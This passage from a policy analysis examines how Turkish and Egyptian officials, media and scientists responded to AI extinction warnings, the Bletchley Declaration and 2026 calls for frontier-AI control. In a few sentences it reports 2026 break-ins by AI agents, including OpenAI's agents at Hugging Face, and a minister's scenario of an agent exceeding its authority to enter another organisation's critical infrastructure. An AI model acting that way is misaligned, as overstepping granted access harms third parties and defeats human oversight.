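Three emigrants have much larger international audiences than any of these scientists. None of the three appears on the October 2024 list of the extinction statement's signatories, and their views differ considerably from Hinton's and from one another's.

The views of Mo Gawdat, an Egyptian who was chief business officer of Google X, the company's experimental lab, come closest to the warnings. In his book *Scary Smart* (2021), he argued that machines more intelligent than people are inevitable and that things will go wrong along the way. He blames people more than machines, because a system that learns from human behaviour will learn greed and aggression if people display them. His main remedy is for people to behave well, as parents do in front of a child. He thinks superintelligent machines could eventually make life much better.

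Gawdat is therefore very worried about AI without predicting extinction. His remedy also assumes that a machine that learns what people value will act on it, which Bengio's argument gives reason to doubt. A machine might learn exactly what people value and still pursue a different goal. If the problem is a badly specified goal, users will not correct it by being polite.

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is easier to misread because he signed the pause letter. Its statement that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" is close to his own work. In a 2021 Washington Post essay, *The AI we should fear is already here*, he argued that alarm about a distant superintelligence distracts from what AI is already doing to work and democracy.

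His economic forecasts are also modest. In a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given labour and capital, by no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years. He presumably does not expect machines to outthink humanity in that time. His support for a pause and binding red lines is consistent with this forecast because he is worried about what companies are doing with weaker systems. A Turkish headline could accurately say that Acemoglu had joined the call for a pause, but not that he feared extinction.

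Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton sociologist who grew up in Turkey and writes for the New York Times, thinks much of the debate is about the wrong danger. In December 2025 she gave a lecture titled *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?* at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. She thinks both pessimists and optimists focus too much on the arrival of superintelligence. She argues that societies rely on some things being difficult. A well-written application, for instance, used to show that somebody had made an effort, and a video used to show that something had happened. Generative AI makes both easy to produce, so institutions that depended on the difficulty can fail even if machines never become more intelligent than people.

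Tufekci is making a claim about priorities, much as Margaret Mitchell did in TRT World's report, although the danger Tufekci describes is more general than the harms Mitchell listed. Tufekci does not prove that extinction is impossible, and her claim does not require her to. It is fair to count her as a Turkish voice of warning only if the warning is about social upheaval.

### Why there were so few voices

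The best-supported explanation for why local scientists were missing from the news is that editors relied on wire copy. Daily Sabah and the Egyptian Gazette both printed agency stories on the warnings without adding local material. A newsroom that works like this will not quote a Turkish or Egyptian scientist unless the agency did so first. Reliance on wire copy does not explain why so few of these scientists signed the warnings.

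A shortage of specialists may explain part of that. The best evidence would be a count of AI safety researchers at Turkish and Egyptian universities, compared with similar countries. Without one, the presence of signatories abroad is a hint that some of the people most likely to sign had left Turkey or Egypt or had never worked there. However, signing the extinction statement did not require expertise in AI. Philosophers, physicists and the chemist from Georgia signed it, and Turkey and Egypt have thousands of professors in those subjects.

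It probably mattered more whether anyone brought the texts to their attention. Turkey had an organised campaign group by the time of the Red Lines call, and at least five people at Turkish universities signed it. No similar Egyptian group is known, and no one at an Egyptian institution appears on the list of signatories. This is consistent with signatures spreading through personal networks, but doesn't prove it. The Red Lines call was also milder than the extinction statement, and by then people in both countries had had almost three years to get used to ChatGPT.

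Professional caution is a plausible explanation in Turkey. In January 2016 more than a thousand academics signed a petition against military operations in Kurdish areas, and prosecutors later charged hundreds of them. Anyone who remembers that might hesitate before signing another open letter. But making demands of Californian laboratories is much safer than criticising the army, and no academic is on record as having avoided the AI letters for this reason. A TÜBİTAK official and a state-school teacher signed the Red Lines call, which is slight evidence against this explanation. There is no evidence either way for Egypt.

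There is better evidence for plain disagreement, at least for individuals. Acemoglu and Tufekci have explained why they would rather discuss other dangers, and Say may hold a similar view. All three are prominent, so they might influence colleagues in Turkey, but two work in the United States. A survey could show whether computer scientists in Turkey and Egypt agree with them by asking how likely they think extinction is.

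AI Safety Türkiye suggests another reason when it remarks that people easily get lost in "our country's busy agenda". The pause letter became news seven weeks after the earthquakes of February 2023, which killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey. The extinction statement came out two days after the second round of the presidential election. Turkish academics and editors had more urgent concerns that spring, but this cannot explain why no one at a Turkish institution was on the extinction statement's main list in October 2024.

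## Turkey's signature of the Bletchley Declaration and official positions since

Five months after the extinction statement, the Turkish government agreed to a milder warning, the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England. The declaration deals mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including Turkey but not Egypt.

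### What Turkey agreed to

The gravest warning in the declaration is that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The governments named two sources of risk, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

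The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". A catastrophe can kill a great many people without ending humanity, and an "issue of control" may be temporary. By signing, Turkey therefore accepted two premises of Bengio's argument, that these systems could do enormous harm and that people might fail to control them, but not his conclusion that they could cause human extinction.

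The declaration also imposes no binding duties. Its verbs are "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve", and the phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" appear a total of five times. The governments planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies that could differ from country to country. They set no deadline, budget, inspection or penalty. A reader commenting on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was pleased by the number of countries but hoped for later agreements "with teeth".

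Turkey gave up very little by signing the Bletchley Declaration. The governments assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" to the developers of frontier systems, and no Turkish laboratory is known to have been developing them. The governments also noted the importance of bridging the "digital divide" and welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, both positions Turkey could easily support.

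The next day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed joint safety testing of new models, according to the British chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023). This was the summit's most practical result. Turkey was not in the group, but neither were China, India or the United Arab Emirates.

Turkey is usually said to have signed the Bletchley Declaration, although the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK Government, 2023) says only that the attending countries "agreed to" it. The countries listed are those represented at the summit, so Egypt's absence from the list does not mean that it refused to join. Britain may not have invited it. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all took part, so the hosts had not overlooked Africa or the Arab world altogether. New Zealand, which had not attended, joined the declaration a year later,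 so attendance was not a requirement for joining.

### A brief item in the news

Ahmet Yozgatlıgil, a professor and deputy minister of industry and technology, represented Turkey at the summit, according to Kıbrıs Manşet's *İngiltere'de "Yapay Zeka Güvenliği Zirvesi" Başladı* (AI Safety Summit begins in England). Two searches found no remarks by him there. Ukraine also sent a deputy minister. *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety*, published by its Ministry of Digital Transformation (2023) on the day of the declaration, includes a statement about AI's uses in attacking and defending computer systems. The Turkish ministry may have published something similar that the searches missed.

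Searches found three Turkish-language news reports on the summit. The one in Kıbrıs Manşet, a Turkish Cypriot site, is mostly about King Charles and Michelle Donelan, the British technology minister. It mentions Turkey's part in the declaration only in the phrase "28 countries, Turkey among them". It quotes the governments' concern about manipulated and misleading content but leaves out the declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm. The report credits no news agency, though its layout looks like agency copy, possibly Anadolu's. Because the site is based in Cyprus, the report is only indirect evidence of what people in Turkey read.

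The nationalist daily Yeniçağ took its report, *Dünyada ilk yapay zeka anlaşmasına varıldı* (World's first AI agreement reached), from the newspaper Karar. The report includes an interview that the head of a British company had given to Euronews. It names the United States, China and the EU as signatories but not Turkey. It also says that companies signed the declaration, though only governments did. Yeniçağ or an earlier source may have confused the declaration with the next day's agreement on testing.

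The third report, by Anadolu, appeared on the web portal Mynet as *Çin eleştirilerine yanıt veren İngiltere Başbakanı Rishi Sunak* (British prime minister Rishi Sunak, responding to criticism over China). In it, Sunak says the summit examined everything from bias to "the most extreme risks, such as completely losing control of AI". Losing control of AI is an existential risk in the wider sense, and Anadolu translated the phrase without softening it. But much of the article is about whether Britain should have invited China. It doesn't mention that Turkey had just agreed to the declaration either, although Anadolu is Turkey's state news agency.

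None of the three reports presented the signature as a national achievement or explained what Turkey would now do about AI. None mentioned the extinction statement, although Altman, Hassabis and Musk were all expected to attend and two of them had signed it. Three are too few to show that no Turkish journalist made the connection.

The Turkish name of the summit may have made the connection harder to see, because *güvenlik* means both "safety" and "security". Somebody who saw only the name might have taken *yapay zeka güvenliği* to mean protecting computers from attackers rather than preventing harm by AI.

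*Yapay Zeka Güvenliği Zirvesi'den Beklentiler* (Expectations of the AI Safety Summit), a 2023 paper by the Istanbul think tank EDAM, explained why the summit would focus on misuse, including deadly misuse, and on loss of control. It also reported that Turkey was attending at deputy-minister level. The organisers had left disinformation and mass unemployment off the agenda on the grounds that governments and existing international bodies could already deal with them. Yet the passage Kıbrıs Manşet quoted from the declaration was about misleading content.

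EDAM also relayed two British criticisms of the summit: that it would focus on technologies that did not exist yet and neglect the harms of existing ones, and that it gave companies too much influence and relied on them to regulate themselves, as governments had done with social media in the early 2010s. EDAM nevertheless considered it a considerable achievement to bring China, the EU, the United States and the technology companies into one meeting. Its account was more balanced than any of the news reports, but it reached a specialist audience.

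### The parliamentary commission

The Turkish parliament's AI commission began work in early 2025. Its full name lists AI's gains first, the need for a legal framework second, and the prevention of risks last. Yusuf Tancan, acting head of the Presidency's Digital Transformation Office, gave evidence at the commission's second meeting on 4 February, according to the parliament's official transcript (TBMM, *Tutanak Dergisi*, 2025).

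Tancan told the members that AI imitates human abilities but has no feelings, consciousness or will. He called it a statistical model trained on data and "not a magic wand". Turning to risks, he said AI could make unforeseen decisions. His examples were biased hiring, a self-driving Uber car that hit a person with a bicycle, and a young Belgian who killed himself after talking with a chatbot about climate change. He had earlier mentioned mass manipulation and autonomous weapons. Ednan Arslan, a member from İzmir, interrupted his account of the crash to ask who should be punished, and Tancan agreed that this was one of the questions to answer.

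Tancan's statement that AI has no will does not answer the extinction warnings because, as David Krueger had pointed out in 2023, a system needs neither consciousness nor goals of its own to threaten humanity. Tancan was introducing the subject to politicians and did not claim to be rebutting anyone. The risks he listed were real cases with victims, a sensible choice for people who have to write laws, but he did not include loss of control.

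Yunus Emre, a member for Istanbul, wanted the commission to consider democracy and human rights as well. He mentioned the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which had opened for signature in September 2024, and said that as far as he knew Turkey had not signed it. If he was right, Turkey had signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration but not yet a treaty that would bind it once ratified. The treaty deals with rights, not frontier AI, so Turkey's not signing it would be better evidence of Ankara's caution about binding texts than of its view of extinction.

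The commission later held a session on ethics, for which TBMM lists three witnesses: Merve Hickok, who spoke by video from Japan; the Cambridge researcher Melike Tanberk, who spoke from London; and the professor Ahmet Ulvi Türkbağ. Its transcript would be the best place to look for testimony on loss of control. Until someone has gone through all the sessions, Tancan's presentation is evidence only of what one government office chose to stress.

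The commission's chair, Fatih Dönmez, was still using a similar list in June 2026. He told a conference in Ankara that AI had acquired advanced reasoning and could manage tasks autonomously, and he named data security, algorithmic bias, disinformation, changes to work and ethical limits as the problems (Topbaş and Toptaş 2026, *Ankara'da "AI Tomorrow Summit 2026" etkinliği düzenlendi*). Anadolu, which reported his remarks, was also the conference's "global communication partner", so it had little reason to question him about what he left out.

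### Ambassadors and artificial general intelligence

Turkish diplomats have been readier to talk about machines as capable as people, though mostly to foreign audiences and in English.

Burak Akçapar, Turkey's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, gave the more worried of two undated speeches, *Multi-Stakeholder Multilateralism for Human Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He cited a prediction by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive within five years. "This may be speculative," he said. "But it is not fiction." He also repeated Schmidt's warning that people are developing AI much faster than they are governing it, and called that a risk "we cannot afford to take".

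Akçapar then spoke about other dangers: deepfake propaganda, attacks on critical infrastructure and a world of "digital elites and digital castaways". He did not describe a system escaping human control, but he asked for joint platforms for safety testing and for independent evaluation, and said that ethics could not be left to voluntary pledges. These measures would be useful against loss of control, whether or not he had it in mind.

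Koray Ertaş, the ambassador in London, was much more optimistic in his *Opening Remarks by Ambassador Ertaş at AIPA Tomorrow London Summit*. He spoke of "AGI on the horizon" and expected it to let its pioneers lead in science and technology, as earlier technological powers had done. His concerns were biased algorithms, lost jobs and malicious use. He said that "safety remains paramount" but did not specify what it would require. In context, "AGI on the horizon" is closer to an advertisement for cooperation between the two countries' technology industries than to a warning, though a journalist could quote it as one.

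At a 2024 AI summit in Turkey held by the telecoms regulator, BTK, the Turkish official Ömer Fatih Sayan went further than either ambassador. According to BTK, he said the ultimate goal of AI was to reach consciousness at or above the human level. This did not strictly contradict Tancan's remark about consciousness, which was about today's systems. Sayan did not treat the goal as alarming in the passage BTK reported. He also expected AI to become a 16-trillion-dollar "pie" by 2030.

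### Safety in the action plan for 2026–2030

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan presented Turkey's AI action plan in Istanbul in June 2026. Invest in Türkiye's official summary, *Türkiye Unveils AI Action Plan at Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), lists the plan's four pillars: Discover, Benefit, Produce and Govern.

| Pillar | Main measures in the official summary |
|---|---|
| Discover | Training for 5 million citizens, 10,000 advanced specialists, 2,000 public datasets |
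| Benefit | AI in public services, at least 1 gigawatt of data centres by 2030 |
| Produce | Growth zones, research and start-up funds, a Turkish language model |
| Govern | At least 10 billion dollars of investment, a single contact point for investors, work on international standards |

In this summary, "Govern" is mainly about investors rather than regulators. The agency that wrote it exists to attract foreign money, so it may well have left out provisions on safety. Erdoğan's own speech included a little more on safety. He promised a regulatory framework with a "proportionate" approach to risk that would protect users' rights, privacy and safety and give investors predictability, according to Gündem Kıbrıs' *Erdoğan*. The Bletchley Declaration also uses "proportionate" to describe good regulation, but so do many governments.

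The dangers Erdoğan described were disinformation and weak cybersecurity. In the speech as printed in Ajans Haber's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan*, he said recent wars had shown that even small gaps in data security could be deadly, and he called digital capacity a deterrent. He was treating AI as a means of power that Turkey must have. A government that thinks this way has more reason to want other countries' most powerful models inspected than to want limits on its own.

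Selçuk Bayraktar, the chairman of Baykar, the defence firm that helped to build T3AI, used the most apocalyptic language at the launch. TRT Haber's *Selçuk Bayraktar* (2026) quotes him warning of an "invasion of machines and machine-people", who would face "inevitable extinction and absolute destruction" (*kaçınılmaz yok oluş ve mutlak yıkım*). *Yok oluş* comes from the same verb that CNN Türk used in its headline on the extinction statement. But Bayraktar's "machine-people" are human beings who have lost faith, love and mercy, and the danger he described was domination by foreign technology companies through phones and social media. A keyword search for extinction in Turkish AI coverage would therefore wrongly count his speech as a warning of human extinction from AI.

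### A firmer text in 2026

South Korea and France hosted the summits that Donelan had announced at Bletchley, and India hosted another in New Delhi. The searches did not cover who attended or signed at those meetings, so it remains unclear whether Turkey continued its support or Egypt joined. The next documented texts date from the autumn of 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents.

On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Turkey joined that day as one of the first 20 countries, and by 22 October there were 30, according to Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026) (Minister Fidan attended the meeting on the "Control of Frontier AI Models"). The call makes three requests:

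- Companies should develop open safety protocols that include mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and give qualified auditors enough access.
- Governments should agree on common standards, report serious incidents jointly and give every country access to the expertise needed for evaluation.
- UN members should consider an international institution that could set standards, allow verification and coordinate governments when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

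This is much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, but it is still a call. Governments need only *consider* the new institution, and a country that joins faces no consequences if it then does nothing.

At the group's first online meeting in October, Foreign Minister Hakan Fidan proposed opening the international network of AI safety and evaluation institutes to every willing country and writing voluntary guidelines for critical areas. He also wanted countries to recognise each other's safety assessments. He argued that the world would trust AI only if all countries had the scientific capacity to check it.

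Fidan linked safety to access, as Akçapar had in Geneva. There is a good technical case for this link, because a country that cannot test a model has to rely on the company that made it or on another government. The link also suits Turkey's interests, since joining the network could bring knowledge and prestige to Turkish institutions. A country may want both without worrying much about extinction.

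Sabah's report, which relies on foreign ministry sources, presents Turkey's early signature as proof of a "principled stance" and praises the country's "constructive role" as a bridge between regions. National prestige is prominent in this report but missing from the three on Bletchley. The headline may have puzzled some readers because Sabah translated "frontier" as *sınır*, the ordinary word for a national border, and *sınır kontrolü* means "border control". EDAM and Yeniçağ had used *öncü* ("pioneering"), which avoids the problem.

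In November Sabah covered another text, a call for common ways to evaluate advanced models, in *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) (Countries and tech giants unite! Three critical moves against AI). The leaders of six countries and the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the call in Paris. The signatories wanted to develop AI safely, so "against AI" in the headline is misleading. Turkey and Egypt were not among the six countries, but the call had been open for signature for only a day when the article came out.

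| Text | Date | Turkey | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Agreed | Not listed |
| Statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Joined at the launch | Unknown |
| Paris call on AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 | Not among the first six | Not among the first six |

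One Turkish minister has since described something close to loss of control. On 7 November, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, the minister of industry and technology, asked the audience at the state broadcaster's TRT World Forum to imagine an AI agent that is assigned to stop cyber threats but exceeds its legitimate authority and gets into another organisation's critical infrastructure. Milliyet's *Bakan Kacır, Türkiye'nin yapay zeka hedeflerini açıkladı* (2026) prints this passage and his conclusion, "We can delegate authority to AI, but never responsibility."

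Kacır's other two examples, a fatal crash by a driverless car and a biased hiring algorithm, were much the same as those Tancan had given parliament in 2025, but the rogue agent was new. He presented it as a thought experiment, although OpenAI's agents had done something similar at Hugging Face that July. He also treated it mainly as a question of who is responsible afterwards. That question is useful after a break-in, when there are victims to compensate and someone to hold to account, but not after human extinction.

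Kacır also complained that a handful of companies own most of the necessary computing power. In DHA's *Bakan Kacır*, he promised that Turkey would help shape a global framework based on human responsibility, safety and the participation of all nations.

### Egypt's thinner record

The best guide to Egyptian policy is *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt*, which the Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression (AFTE), a rights group in Cairo, published in July 2026. It traces the government's interest to a National Council for AI founded in 2019. A first strategy followed in 2021 and a second, which runs until 2030, in 2025. The government has also issued a charter for responsible AI and, in March 2026, guidelines for generative AI. Members of parliament have proposed several bills, and the government is drafting its own. According to AFTE, the main aim of the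 national strategy is to use AI in government work.

AFTE divides AI into safe forms that already exist and "dangerous but hypothetical forms". It puts ChatGPT in the first group and describes the results of such systems as predictable. It puts AGI in the second group and expects it to adapt independently of its makers and be difficult to control. It adds that even the "safe" systems have caused real problems.

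The 28 governments at Bletchley took nearly the opposite view, writing that the capabilities of frontier models, which included the most advanced ones of 2023, "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The break-ins of 2026 support the governments' view. If AFTE's division is common among people who work on AI policy in Egypt, it would help explain why they might treat loss of control as a problem for the distant future. A single report by a rights group cannot establish that the division is common, and it doesn't show what the government thinks.

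The searches did not cover Egyptian officials' speeches at the UN or at home, so they support no conclusion about the government's view of human extinction from AI. Egypt's votes and statements on AI resolutions in the General Assembly would be a good place to start looking.

Egyptian newspapers have, however, reported other governments' alarm. In July 2026 Al-Shorouk printed a report from the British agency PA Media that Yvette Cooper, Britain's foreign secretary, had called for an international agreement on AI security. She said the world must not wait for "the equivalent of Hiroshima in AI". The report also cited a warning from a UN committee on AI, probably the panel to which Melahat Bilge Demirköz was elected, that weak risk management could have "catastrophic results". It described the Bletchley summit as a success on which Britain could build. It did not include the Egyptian government's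 view.

### Whether the signature and the coverage conflict

In 2023 the Turkish government sent a deputy minister to agree to a mild text, and the few press reports treated the summit as British news. The signature and the limited coverage hardly contradict each other, since a country can have sound diplomatic reasons to sign, such as a seat at later meetings and good relations with the host, without its officials or editors having a firm view about the danger.

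Autumn 2026 is a better test, because by then the Turkish government had joined a more demanding text and its foreign minister was making proposals. In September TRT Haber ran the headline *Yapay zekanın yanlış ellere geçmesi varoluşsal tehlike yaratabilir* (AI falling into the wrong hands could create an existential danger) over a report on industry figures and leaders meeting to discuss the risks. In October Habertürk published *Bilim insanlarından yapay zekâ için uluslararası denetim çağrısı* (Scientists call for international oversight of AI), which drew on Reuters. It reported that about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, wanted an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Its account of what governments were doing described the positions of the EU and the United States but didn't mention that, a month earlier, Turkey had joined a call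 for governments to consider a similar institution.

These few reports took the danger from foreign agencies and Turkey's response from the foreign ministry, and none covered both. This is probably because newsrooms assign technology and diplomacy to different desks. Nothing suggests that the government wanted the two kept apart, and it had some reason to want credit for the response.

Stronger evidence of official concern would be an action that took money, effort or political risk. Examples would include a Turkish law requiring independent testing of AI models before release, a public institute with the staff and computing power to test frontier models, or a record of Turkish negotiators asking for tougher wording at Bletchley. Kacır's ministry sent the deputy minister to that summit, so a Turkish reporter could start by asking the ministry what it has done about the declaration since.
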